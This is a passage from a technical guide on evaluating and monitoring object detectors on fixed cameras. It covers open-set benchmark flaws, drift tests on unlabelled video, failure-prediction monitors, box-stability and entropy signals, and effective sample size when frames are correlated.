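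Even a perfect filter would therefore appear to make errors. If 13% of the 400 boxes in the example are on known objects, that is 52 boxes. A filter that rejected every unknown object and kept 95% of the known ones would pass 49 boxes, so its FPR95 would be about 12% instead of zero.

Wu and colleagues found the reverse fault in the familiar images, some of which contained unlabelled unknown objects such as camels and penguins. If 20 of the 1,000 familiar boxes are on camels that the detector mislabelled, a filter is right to reject all 20. But the benchmark counts them towards the 50 rejections it allows, so the cut-off has to be looser and lets more unknown objects through elsewhere. Both faults make FPR95 higher than it should be, so earlier filters were probably better than their published results.

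Image classification has had the same problem. *ICONIC-444* (2026) describes "unknown" test classes for ImageNet that overlap with known ones, as hayfields do with hay. It also describes sky photographs that contain aeroplanes.

The benchmark has another fault that makes detectors look safer than they are. A filter can only judge boxes that the detector has drawn, so images without any boxes drop out of the calculation. Montoya and colleagues counted them for an ordinary Faster R-CNN and for one trained with VOS, a method meant to help it reject unknown objects:

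| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | No boxes, Faster R-CNN | No boxes, with VOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Open Images | 27% | 24% |
| VOC | COCO | 36% | 33% |
| BDD100K | Open Images | 59% | 54% |
| BDD100K | COCO | 45% | 40% |

In the worst case, published FPR95 values covered only about 40% of the images. If a driving detector fails to draw a box around a camel in the road, neither FPR95 nor AUROC changes.

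Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images by hand and sorted the rest by how much their objects resemble the known classes. For VOC, "near" objects include foxes, which resemble dogs, and laptops, which resemble televisions, while "far" objects resemble none of the known classes. They call the unfamiliar images for BDD100K "farther" because those images have even less in common with street scenes. They then tested several filters on Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR.

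On average, the systems found and flagged about 14% of the near objects (those that resemble a known class). Of the far objects, they flagged about 3% with filters based on class scores and about 9% with filters based on internal features. Near objects also got a known label more often. So a near object is more likely to get a box, which may carry the wrong label, while a very unfamiliar object usually gets no box. AUROC and FPR95 hardly differed between near and far objects.

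These recall figures depend on the threshold for drawing a box, and a lower threshold would give the filters more boxes to examine. The figures also leave out objects that COCO's annotators missed, but counting them would not raise recall from 3% to a high level unless the detectors had found mainly those objects.

Wu and colleagues tried to prevent the false boxes by fine-tuning detectors on images of objects that resemble the known classes, teaching them to treat those objects as background. False detections on unknown objects fell by 72% to 91%, depending on the detector and the training data. This would help a people counter that mistakes mannequins for visitors. But the method works by making the detector ignore unknown objects, so the robot would miss the ladder instead of mislabeling it.

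### Self-aware object detection

A system can also reject a whole image and ask a person to look at it. In their 2023 paper on self-aware object detectors, Oksuz and colleagues argue that this is easier to test than rejecting single boxes, because nobody can clearly distinguish an unknown object from background unless every pixel in the training images has a label. Their task requires a detector to accept or reject each image, give calibrated scores on the images it accepts, and stay accurate when the images change.

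The test has two versions, one for everyday scenes and one for driving. In each, the familiar images come from a different dataset from the training images, and the evaluator also applies synthetic corruptions like those in COCO-C.

| Test images | Number | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Known objects, not corrupted | 45,000 | Accept |
| Known objects, corruption severity 1 or 3 | 45,000 at each level | Accept |
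| Known objects, corruption severity 5 | 45,000 | Accept or reject, with no penalty for rejecting |
| No known objects | 110,000 | Reject |

The system accepts an image if its uncertainty is below a cut-off. Oksuz and colleagues calculate this uncertainty by subtracting each box's score from 1 and averaging the results for the three most confident boxes. If those boxes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the image's uncertainty is 0.2. For Faster R-CNN on everyday scenes, this method separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 94.1%. Adding up the uncertainty of all boxes instead gave 20.9%, much worse than guessing, probably because a familiar but busy scene has more boxes and so a larger total.

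The AUROC was higher for stranger images, rising from 83.7% for unfamiliar everyday objects from Objects365 to 97.6% for wildlife photographs and 99.8% for pictures of house numbers. Montoya found the reverse for single objects, where the strangest were the hardest to find. The two results are consistent because a detector that recognises nothing in an image draws no confident boxes, so the image is easy to reject even though the object in it is impossible to locate.

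The same logic creates a problem for a fixed camera, because an empty corridor also produces no confident boxes. If its three best boxes score 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, its uncertainty is 0.93, and the system would send it to a person along with nearly all the night's other frames. The benchmark doesn't include this case, since all of its familiar images contain known objects. A frame with a clearly visible guard and an unknown object could have the opposite problem. If the detector also draws confident boxes around nearby objects, such as a chair and a desk, the system accepts the frame and the unknown object goes unnoticed. *UNI-OOD* presents a more recent method that uses a vision-language model and is designed to judge objects and images together. The paper criticises most image-level methods for assuming one dominant object per picture.

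Oksuz and colleagues combine accuracy, calibration, performance under shift and rejection in a single score, Detection Awareness Quality, which penalises failures that mAP leaves out. An operator still needs the separate measurements, because how serious each kind of failure is depends on the site.

### What "unknown" means for an open-vocabulary detector

A user can prompt an open-vocabulary detector for anything, but *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* argues that objects can still be unknown to it because the list of prompts is finite. If the list is "person, car", a deer is as unknown as it would be to an ordinary detector with those two classes. The paper found that such models often gave objects outside the list one of the listed names. When the models were tuned for high recall, their precision was very low, and vice versa.

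Adding many more names to the list lowered performance on both the objects of interest and unknown ones. An operator therefore can't make a detector reliable on unknown objects by prompting it with a very long list of names.

"Unknown" can also mean that an object was absent from the model's pretraining images, but outsiders can rarely check that. To get around this, *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used an image generator to paint new objects onto roads in real photographs. Faster R-CNN did very badly, with an area under the precision-recall curve below 2.5%. All of the open-vocabulary detectors did better, which the paper attributes to their training on large collections of images and text. But the misses clustered in certain parts of the picture. Grounding DINO often found objects painted where the original photograph had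 an obstacle but missed objects painted elsewhere on the same road. A site test should therefore place an object at several points in the camera's view.

A user can also prompt for an object that isn't in the image, and the detector may report it anyway. Ordinary detectors don't have this error in the same form. As the Roboflow100-VL results showed, detectors look better when the prompts name only objects that are present. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), which used detectors to check the output of other models, mentions in passing that the open-vocabulary detector OmDet often reported objects that weren't in the image, but gives no error rate.

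*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) measured the error with pairs of images, an original and a copy from which an editor had removed an essential part of an object. It tested two open-vocabulary detectors, OWLv2 and YOLOE, at their default thresholds and at lower thresholds chosen to detect more of the parts that were present.

| Result | OWLv2 | YOLOE |
|---|---|---|
| Default threshold: part found in the original | 47.4% | 8.0% |
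| Default threshold: no part reported after removal | 83.8% | 97.4% |
| Lower threshold: part found in the original | 80.5% | 69.5% |
| Lower threshold: no part reported after removal | 41.5% | 54.2% |

At the default threshold, YOLOE almost never reported a removed part, but only because it reported hardly any parts at all. According to the paper, the default of 0.25, which all YOLO models share, may not suit this version. With a threshold low enough to find 80.5% of the real parts, OWLv2 also reported the removed part in 58.5% of the edited images. Its AUROC was 0.71, so if one image with the part and one without it were drawn at random, the image without it would get the higher score about three times in ten.

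This is a hard test because the rest of the object suggests the missing part. Prompting for something unrelated to the scene, such as an elephant in a car park, should cause fewer errors. The dataset is also small, and the paper presents it as evidence that the problem exists, not as a ranking of models.

Open-vocabulary detectors can also miss objects, so a lack of detections doesn't prove that an object is absent. *DASH* (2025) collected images that lead vision-language models to report objects that aren't there, and used OWLv2 with a cautious threshold to discard images that contained the object. A manual check of ten of the remaining images per object found the object in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous. Most of the errors came from a few classes, such as pots and taps, which OWLv2 missed even in plain view. The 5.2% is not a miss rate, since nobody counted how many images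 with the object OWLv2 had correctly discarded. But because the errors were concentrated in a few classes, an operator who adds a new prompt can't assume it will work as well as the old ones. Each prompt needs its own threshold and its own test on frames with and without the object.

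## Monitoring a feed without labels

Tests like these need labelled frames, but an operator with a new camera often has only unlabelled video. Software can check that video for changes in the images, such as those caused by a dirty lens or fog, or for a drop in the detector's accuracy. Either can happen without the other. After someone repaints a building, every frame looks different, but the detector may still find people just as reliably. If night staff switch to dark uniforms that the detector misses, accuracy can fall sharply while the mostly black frames barely change.

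### Testing whether the images have changed

A two-sample test compares a reference set of frames with a new batch. Software first reduces each frame to a few numbers, called features, such as average brightness, values from a neural network, or the detector's confidence scores. The test then gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same source.

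The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test handles one feature at a time. For every value $x$, it takes the share of frames at or below $x$ in each set, and then finds the largest gap between the two shares:

$$KS = \sup_x \left|F(x) - F_{ref}(x)\right|$$

Suppose 10% of the reference frames have a brightness of 100 or less, compared with 40% of the new frames. The gap at that value is 0.30, so KS is at least 0.30. Whether chance could explain a gap this large depends on the number of frames. With 500 frames in each set, chance produces a gap above 0.09 only about 5% of the time. With 20 frames in each set, that 5% threshold rises to about 0.43.

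A neural network may supply dozens of features, and testing each one adds another chance of a false alarm. With 32 independent features tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each feature is tested at 0.05/32, or about 0.16%. With 500 frames in each set, this raises the gap needed to flag a feature from 0.09 to 0.12. DataEval also offers a less strict correction, which limits the share of false alarms among the flagged features and suits users who want to know which features changed.

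Separate tests can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose the bright reference frames are sharp and the dark ones are blurred, but in the new batch it is the other way round. Brightness and sharpness may each have the same distribution as before, so the KS test finds nothing. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It uses a similarity $k$ between two frames, which is near 1 if their features are almost identical and near 0 if they are very different:

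$$MMD^2 = \overline{k}(ref, ref) + \overline{k}(new, new) - 2\,\overline{k}(ref, new)$$

The bars stand for averages over pairs of frames. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the reference set, 0.62 within the new batch and 0.45 between them, the result is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.32. A permutation test then checks whether 0.32 is unusually large. It pools all the frames, splits them at random into two sets many times, and recalculates MMD for each split. If 10 of 1,000 random splits give a value that high, the p-value is about 1%. MMD is slow on large sets, because ten times as many frames means 100 times as many pairs. The user also has to choose how quickly $k$ falls as two frames become less alike.

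The choice of reference often matters more than the choice of test. If the reference is the detector's training set, a test will flag almost any new camera because its background, height and lens are different, which the operator already knows. Frames from the camera's own first weeks are a better reference for detecting later changes, but they don't show how accurate the detector was in those weeks.

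A test on enough frames will also flag differences too small to matter. One of DataEval's tests trains a network to compress and rebuild normal images, then checks whether it rebuilds new ones less accurately. Suppose the average error rises by 0.05 standard deviations. With 10,000 frames, the test statistic is 0.05 × √10,000 = 5, far above the 1.64 needed at the 5% level. DataEval therefore calculates the statistic as if the batch had at most 75 frames, which lowers it to 0.43. The average error then has to rise by about 0.2 standard deviations to trigger an alarm.

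### Why video breaks these tests

The standard versions of these tests treat every frame as an independent draw, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. A delivery van parked in view for 20 minutes appears in 1,200 frames at one frame per second, and the test counts it as 1,200 separate pieces of evidence that the feed has changed.

A rough formula shows how much this matters. If a feature has a correlation of $\rho$ between consecutive frames, and the correlation fades steadily over time, then $n$ frames contain about as much information about the feature's average as

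$$n_{eff} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent frames. With a correlation of 0.99, 10,000 frames are worth about 50. A KS test on two sets of 10,000 frames flags any gap above 0.02, but with only 50 independent frames in each set, gaps of up to about 0.27 are normal. The test would raise alarms constantly on a feed that hadn't changed.

A permutation test has the same fault if it shuffles single frames. An operator can shuffle whole days instead, but then needs many of them. With seven reference days and one new day, there are only eight ways to choose which day is the new one, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/8, or 12.5%. To reach 5%, the operator needs at least 19 reference days.

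The cycle of day and night can cause false alarms. Suppose half of the reference frames are bright and half are dark. A batch recorded at noon contains only bright frames, so the gap in brightness reaches 0.5 and the test raises an alarm. It raises another at midnight. Comparing whole days with whole days prevents these alarms but hides short failures. If something ruins the images for one hour in 24, the gap on any feature is at most 1/24, or about 0.04.

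Comparing each hour with the same hour on earlier days is a reasonable compromise, although the time of sunset shifts within weeks. DataEval can also treat day and night images as separate groups when it scores single frames, so that both count as normal, but an image from a covered lens at noon might then pass as a night image.

In *Addressing Generalization Failure in Deep Detection Models for Fishing Trawler Video Analytics*, Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues used a dataset of images from trawler surveillance video. They set aside foggy, dark and otherwise difficult images and trained YOLOv5 detectors on most of the rest. The detectors did worst on the difficult images, but they also lost some accuracy on a separate test set from the dataset's organisers.

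The team then tried to detect the shift without labels, using a design that had been among the best in an earlier comparison by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton. A network called an autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and KS tests with a Bonferroni correction compare those numbers. This design couldn't distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of neighbouring frames. Familiar validation frames covered only a small part of the training images' range, so they looked different from the training set as a whole. The paper gives no error rates for this version.

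They solved this by reducing the list to two numbers per image and comparing each batch only with its nearest neighbours among the training images. A batch now passes if it resembles any part of the training set. They tested this on 1,000 random batches of each size, with the alarm level set at 5%.

| Frames per batch | Familiar images wrongly flagged | Organisers' test set flagged | Difficult images flagged |
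|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| 500 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 16.4% | 6.2% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 12.1% | 86.7% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 8.1% | 99.9% | 100% |

The new version reliably detects the difficult images in batches of 500 frames or more, but it also flags familiar images more often than the intended 5%. At one frame per second, a batch of 500 takes about eight minutes, so a false-alarm rate of 10.7% means about 18 false alarms a day. A live feed would probably be harder still, because its consecutive frames are much more alike than those in the test batches, which the team drew at random from the whole set.

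A p-value depends on the number of frames as well as the size of the shift, so it can indicate how severe a shift is only if the batch size stays fixed. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest that p-values could also indicate severity. In their results, the test flagged the organisers' test set in 0.2% of batches of 500 frames and 99.9% of batches of 2,500, although the images and the detectors' accuracy were the same.

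### Monitoring image quality

A general test for unusual images may flag a sharp picture of a new scene and pass a blurred picture of a familiar one. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a monitor meant to respond only to damage such as blur, noise, compression and low resolution.

They attached a small network to several layers of a detector. During training, they damaged two different photographs in the same way and taught the network to give them similar outputs, while pushing apart the outputs for images with different damage. The network therefore learns to ignore the scene. The average output for clean images serves as the reference point, and the degradation score of a new frame is

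$$S_{deg} = 1 - z \cdot \mu$$

Here $z$ is the network's output for the frame and $\mu$ is the clean reference, both scaled to length 1. A score of 0 means the frame's output points in the same direction as the clean reference. The user sets the alarm threshold from clean frames, for example so that 1% of them exceed it. The method needs no frames labelled as failures and does not change the detector.

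Becker and colleagues tested the monitor on COCO images with synthetic corruptions not identical to those used in training. With YOLOv10-m as the detector, the AUROC for telling damaged images from clean ones was 88.6% for the mildest corruptions and 97.1% for the most severe. The detector's confidence, which was the best output-based signal at the highest severity, reached 52.9% for the mildest and 77.7% for the most severe. Confidence is a weak warning here because severe damage can stop the detector from producing any boxes, which leaves few scores to examine.

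The monitor also worked without retraining on damaged images from five other datasets, including traffic and drone footage, with a lowest AUROC of 82.8%. Real weather was harder. For heavy snow, heavy rain and dense fog, the AUROC ranged from 64.2% to 97.3%, depending on the dataset and on whether training had included artificial weather. These tests with real images did not separately compare day and night.

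Becker and colleagues acknowledge that a degradation score doesn't estimate how many detections are correct. Michaelis and colleagues found that fog, which changes the whole image, can harm detection less than noise in a few pixels. A detector can also mistake a mannequin for a person in a clean frame.

The operator may need to recalibrate the threshold for each camera, but this can hide a loss of accuracy. If a camera is always slightly out of focus, the monitor may raise alarms continuously until the operator recalibrates the threshold on that camera's frames. After that, the blur counts as normal even if it lowers the detector's accuracy.

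### Why unlabelled frames don't determine accuracy

Estimating accuracy is harder than detecting a change. The main obstacle is that the same video can be consistent with different levels of accuracy, and more video doesn't remove it. For example, cameras in two yards could record identical video in which the detector draws correct boxes around 100 people under the lamps and none around 100 dark patches along an unlit fence. The patches could be shadows in one yard, where recall would be 100%, and people in the other, where it would be 50%.

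Everything software can calculate from the video, including brightness, confidence scores and box stability, is the same for both yards. Any recall estimate based on the video must therefore be the same for both and wrong for at least one. An estimate of 75%, for example, would be off by 25 points in each yard.

Accuracy depends on $P(Y \mid X)$, the distribution of correct answers for each image, but unlabelled frames contain information only about $P(X)$, the distribution of the images themselves. So a method that estimates accuracy from the frames alone has to assume something about the correct answers.

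Two real yards would never produce identical video, and a person could easily tell people from shadows in most frames, but that would mean labelling the frames. If a model does it instead, it relies on labelled images from elsewhere, and the operator has to assume that what it learned from them also holds at the new camera.

One such assumption is that images that look alike have the same correct answers everywhere. An operator could then take the recall for each condition from labelled images elsewhere and calculate a weighted average for the new feed, as in the earlier car park and harbour example. But those images may not cover every condition. Suppose recall is 90% by day and 60% at dusk, and the labelled images include no night scenes, so recall at night could be anything from 0% to 100%. If 60% of the people on the new feed appear by day, 20% at dusk and 20% at night, recall on the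 whole feed could be anywhere between 66% and 86%.

### Predicting failures from the detector's features

The most direct approach is to train a second model to recognise when the detector is failing. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) did this for driving images in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*. They trained Faster R-CNN on part of a dataset, ran it on other labelled images and calculated mAP for each frame. They counted frames below a chosen mAP as failures.

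For each frame, they also took the output of the last layer of the detector's backbone. This output consists of many small maps, each of which responds to a different visual pattern. They recorded the mean, maximum and standard deviation of every map and trained a classifier to predict failures from these numbers. Training the classifier requires labels, but it can then run on a new feed without them.

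The next table shows how well this worked on KITTI and BDD100K, two driving datasets. The detector and the classifier were trained on images from the same dataset. Each cell gives the result for a smaller backbone, then a larger one.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC | Low-mAP frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 90.2% / 84.6% | 59.1% / 66.0% |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 82.0% / 79.5% | 55.4% / 52.4% |
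| KITTI | BDD100K | 85.6% / 82.5% | 81.8% / 78.7% |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 69.6% / 58.7% | 79.3% / 81.4% |

The classifier flagged about 80% of the low-mAP frames in unfamiliar data (last column), but that doesn't show it is more useful there. In the last row, with the larger backbone, its AUROC was only 58.7%, not much better than guessing, so it must have flagged many good frames to catch 81.4% of the bad ones. Rahman and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. They also tried the average confidence of the boxes as a warning signal, and its AUROC ranged from 32.0% to 71.0%.

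mAP for a single frame fluctuates a lot, even between neighbouring frames. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, therefore predicted mAP for windows of ten frames. Their new monitor takes features from all layers of the backbone and places each window in one of five bands, from 0–0.2 to 0.8–1.0.

They also changed the training data. They trained the detector on one dataset and the monitor on a second, labelled dataset that the detector had not seen, so that the monitor's training examples included failures caused by a shift. They ran the final test on a third dataset. The three were KITTI, BDD100K and Waymo, another collection of driving video.

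The new monitor spotted windows with an mAP50 below 0.4 with an AUROC between 86.0% and 92.9% across two detectors and four combinations of datasets. Simpler monitors, which used only the last layer or statistics about the boxes, reached 52.8% to 74.6%. The new monitor still put 18% to 35% of windows in the wrong band. The results are encouraging because the test data was new to both the detector and the monitor, but they depend on the three datasets being fairly similar. All three show roads filmed from cars. The monitor works only if failures in the new place produce internal features similar to those from failures in its training data, and nobody has shown that this holds for a camera on a warehouse ceiling. Rahman and colleagues also removed all objects less than 25 pixels wide or high, which on a security camera could include many distant people.

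Monitors that predict mAP have two further drawbacks for a fixed camera. mAP is undefined for a frame with no objects, so the monitors have no target value to train on for the empty frames that make up most of a quiet feed. mAP can also stay high when the detector misses one person but finds everything else.

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, address the second drawback by predicting whether a frame contains any missed object. They fine-tuned two detectors on each driving dataset, ran them on held-out labelled images and marked every frame in which the detector missed an object. They then trained a small network to predict these marks from four layers of the detector's backbone, with more weight on the layers that proved most informative.

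| Detector | Dataset | AUROC | Frames with a miss that the monitor failed to flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | KITTI | 91.2% | 21.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | KITTI | 84.2% | 19.9% |
| DETR | BDD100K | 80.5% | 13.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 71.6% | 3.1% |

The last column needs the same caution as before, because a monitor that flagged every frame would miss no bad ones. The monitor for Faster R-CNN on BDD100K failed to flag the fewest bad frames but was the worst at separating them from good ones, so it may have flagged most frames. For DETR on KITTI, an older monitor that used only the last layer had a lower AUROC, 89.1%, but left only 6.0% of the frames with a miss unflagged. Operators should therefore compare monitors at the thresholds they would use.

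Keser and Knoll tested each monitor on held-out images from the same dataset as its training images. The results show that a detector's features contain clues about its misses, but not whether the monitor works after a shift, when an operator would need it most.

### Judging a detector by the stability of its boxes

Other methods need no examples of failures. They assume that a good detector draws nearly the same boxes when something minor changes. The Box Stability Score, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes this change inside the detector by randomly switching off some features. Manoharan and colleagues, who developed a similar method, say the Box Stability Score correlates with labelled measures but is mainly suited to choosing between models during training, because it needs access to the detector's internal features.

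Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, change the image instead. They make nine versions of each image with slightly different brightness, contrast, colour, sharpness, blur or noise, and run the detector on all of them. The objects stay in the same place, so the boxes should too. For each pair of versions $i$ and $j$, software matches the boxes one to one, ignores overlaps of 0.5 or less, and averages the IoU of the matched boxes. The Cumulative Consensus Score (CCS) is the average over all pairs:

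$$\gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{|A_{ij}|}\sum_{(k,l)\in A_{ij}} IoU(k,l) \qquad CCS = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\gamma_{ij}$$

$M$ is the number of versions and $A_{ij}$ is the set of matched boxes. If two versions have no matching boxes, $\gamma_{ij}$ is 0.

The paper illustrates this with three versions of an image. The first two each have two boxes, which match with IoUs of 0.5625 and 0.60, so their score is 0.581. The third has one box, which matches a box in the second with an IoU of 0.588, but its overlap with the first is 0.473, too low to count. The CCS is (0.581 + 0.588 + 0)/3 = 0.39. The detector lost an object between the second and third versions, but this didn't lower that pair's score because the average includes only matched boxes.

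Manoharan and colleagues report that CCS agrees with labelled measures more than 90% of the time about which of two detectors did better on an image. The figure covers only these pairwise comparisons. They trained detectors to find cars and trucks in Open Images photographs and tested them on 1,000 KITTI driving images. They compared CCS with F1, with PDQ's pair score adapted for ordinary boxes, and with Optimal Correction Cost (OC-cost), which measures how much the boxes would have to change to be correct.

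| Detectors compared | Images counted for F1 | Agreement with F1 | With OC-cost | With PDQ's pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet | 130 | 95.4% | 88.9% | 76.4% |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 148 | 91.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% |
| RetinaNet, older and newer version | 128 | 89.1% | 91.4% | 71.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, weak and strong version | 217 | 73.3% | 76.9% | 62.3% |

Only three of the twelve figures exceed 90%. They also leave out most of the images. In the first comparison, the researchers excluded 870 of the 1,000 images because the two detectors were nearly tied on F1 or CCS. CCS agreed with F1 on 124 of the other 130.

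The researchers used labels to decide which differences in CCS were too small to count. With a looser cut-off for the first pair, agreement with F1 fell to 75.1%. An operator without labels can't choose the cut-off this way, but a cut-off chosen on another dataset might work.

CCS was still much better than simpler signals. Average confidence agreed with F1 on 55.4% of the images counted for it, and the stability of the box count agreed on 46.3%, so both were close to chance. Manoharan and colleagues found similar patterns on COCO and BDD100K, but they give no figures for these datasets and no separate results for night.

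A simplified proof in the paper explains why stability might indicate accuracy, and also when it wouldn't. Suppose an image contains one object and the detector finds it in each version with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two versions agree if the detector finds the object in both or misses it in both:

$$P(\text{agreement}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

With $p$ at 0.9, agreement is 0.82, and with $p$ at 0.6 it is 0.52, so the better detector is more consistent. But with $p$ at 0.1, agreement is 0.82 again, so the proof assumes that both detectors are right more than half of the time. The actual CCS, by contrast, gives 0 to pairs without any boxes. A detector that never draws a box therefore can't get a high score, but a detector that correctly draws nothing in an empty corridor also gets 0.

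### Uncertainty as a warning

Operators may hope that a detector at least becomes less certain when it starts to fail. One way to measure its uncertainty is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the detector on the same image several times with different parts of the network switched off at random. Software averages the class probabilities from all runs and calculates their entropy. For a single yes-or-no decision with probability $p$,

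$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

so a probability of 0.9 gives 0.47 and a probability of 0.5 gives the maximum of 1.

*Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) applied this to three detectors on COCO and on COCO-O, the collection of familiar objects in unusual forms. The table shows mAP and the rise in entropy for COCO-O's weather and tattoo images.

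| Detector | mAP, COCO | mAP, weather | mAP, tattoos | Entropy rise, weather | Entropy rise, tattoos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8x | 49.9 | 41.3 | 15.6 | 9% | 22% |
| RT-DETRx | 44.9 | 39.3 | 13.7 | 1% | 33% |
| Faster R-CNN | 27.0 | 16.8 | 6.4 | 38% | 97% |

Entropy tended to rise as mAP fell, but not in every case. RT-DETRx had lower entropy on sketches than on handmade objects, although its mAP on sketches was 8.3 points lower. It also lost 5.6 points of mAP on the weather images with almost no change in entropy. YOLOv8x lost more than two-thirds of its mAP on tattoos, but its entropy rose by only 22%.

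The rise in entropy for Faster R-CNN isn't directly comparable with the results for the other two detectors, because Müller and colleagues had to use a different formula for it. Faster R-CNN divides a total probability of 1 among all classes. The other two detectors make a separate yes-or-no decision for each of COCO's 80 classes, and their entropy is the average over those 80 decisions.

This average can change little even when the detector becomes much less sure of the class it named. On ordinary COCO images, RT-DETRx averaged 0.0936 per class, or about 7.5 summed over the 80 classes. The class named on the box can contribute at most 1 of that 7.5. If the detector went from certain that a box contained a person to 50% confident, the total would rise by at most about 15%. An operator using entropy as a warning should probably track the named class separately.

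A small rise could still be a useful warning if entropy is steady on familiar images. A 22% rise would stand out if ordinary batches varied by 2%, but not if they varied by 30%. Averages for whole datasets don't show how much batches vary. Entropy also covers only the boxes that pass the confidence threshold, so an object without a box doesn't affect it.

### People the detector always misses in the dark

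A constant error is a hard test for all of these methods. Suppose 400 people cross a car park each night. The detector finds the 300 who walk under the lamps, with high confidence, and never draws a box around the 100 who walk along an unlit fence. Recall has been 75% since the day of installation. From how each method works, these are its likely responses:

| Monitor | Likely response |
|---|---|
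| Two-sample test against the camera's earlier nights | No alarm, because tonight looks like every other night |
| Two-sample test against daytime training images | An alarm every night, whether or not anyone is at the fence |
| Degradation score | Alarms on most dark frames or on few of them, depending on its calibration |
| Entropy or average confidence | No alarm, because only the people under the lamps have scores |
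| Cumulative Consensus Score | A high score when people under the lamps are in view |
| Predictor of low mAP or missed objects | A possible alarm, if its training data included similar misses |

CCS can even be higher for the worse detector. Suppose a frame shows one person under a lamp and another at the fence. A detector that finds only the person under the lamp, with an average IoU of 0.95 between versions, has a CCS of 0.95. A second detector finds both people. Its average IoU is also 0.95 for the person under the lamp, but 0.70 for the person at the fence, where its boxes move slightly. Its CCS is therefore (0.95 + 0.70)/2, or about 0.83.

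Making the image brighter doesn't necessarily help. Manoharan and colleagues change the brightness by only about 10%, because larger changes would no longer be minor. If a person differs from the fence by three brightness levels out of 255, multiplying the image by 1.1 increases the difference to 3.3, and adding 10 to every pixel doesn't change it.

The trained predictors have the best chance because they use features from the whole frame and don't depend on boxes. The first monitor by Rahman and colleagues correctly flagged some night frames. But a predictor may learn only that dark frames often contain misses. If it flags every dark frame and one in 100 contains a person at the fence, 99% of its alarms are false. It also learns from annotators' labels, so if the annotators couldn't see the people in the dark either, those frames count as successes in its training data.

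Monitors are much better at detecting sudden changes than errors that were present from the start. If a lamp fails, brightness drops at once, and a test against earlier nights can pick that up within minutes. The misses at the fence were there from the start, so finding them requires an independent record of who was there, such as the times a guard writes down while walking along the fence.

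## Sampling error, label errors and a labelled sample from the feed

A person who labels frames from the camera itself can find errors that monitoring software misses. Nobody can label every frame, so the result is an estimate from a sample. It can be wrong because the chosen frames happened to be easier or harder than the rest, or because the annotators made mistakes.

### Why 5,000 frames can be worth fewer than 100

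Suppose a team tests a detector on 500 frames from each of ten cameras. Each frame contains one person, and the detector finds the person in 80% of the 5,000 frames. If the frames were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.1 percentage points. But frames from one camera share a lens, an angle, a background and often the same people, so a detector that fails on one frame is more likely to fail on the others.

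Let $n$ be the total number of frames, $m$ the number per camera and $\rho$ the correlation between the results on two frames from the same camera. The effective sample size is the number of independent frames that would give an equally precise estimate:

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives this formula for repeated answers from an AI model, but it also applies to frames. With a correlation of 0.1, the 5,000 frames are equivalent to 5,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.1), or about 98, independent frames. The margin of error rises from 1.1 to 7.9 points.

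Even a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to large differences between cameras. When the average detection rate is 80%, the rate varies between cameras with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 13 percentage points, so rates of 67% and 93% would both be unremarkable.

Labelling more frames from the same cameras therefore adds little:

| Cameras | Frames per camera | Frames labelled | Effective sample size |
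|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 85 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 98 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 357 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 847 |

Frames from ten cameras can never provide more information than 10/0.1, or 100, independent frames, however many the team labels. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds the same kind of limit for correlated human judgments. Five frames from each of 100 cameras provide more than three times as much information as 500 frames from each of ten.

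This calculation applies when the team wants to know how well the detector will do on other cameras. If the team will only ever use these ten, the differences between them are part of the performance it is measuring, not sampling error. Frames from one camera are still correlated over time, so the sample has to cover many separate days and visits.

Some video researchers already account for the correlation between frames. In *RipBench*, Dumitriu, Ralhan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of rip currents (dangerous flows of water away from a beach) on 9,559 video frames. They calculated confidence intervals for their main results with the video, not the frame, as the unit. Pooling thousands of correlated frames as if they were independent is a form of pseudo-replication, according to *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?* (2026), a paper on detecting violence in video.

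### A bootstrap that resamples cameras

The formula works for a simple proportion, such as the share of people found. mAP is harder because it ranks the detections from all frames together and then averages over classes. The usual solution is a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the test by drawing new samples from the old one. To respect the grouping, the evaluator draws whole cameras:

1. Run the detector once and store its boxes and the annotated boxes by camera.
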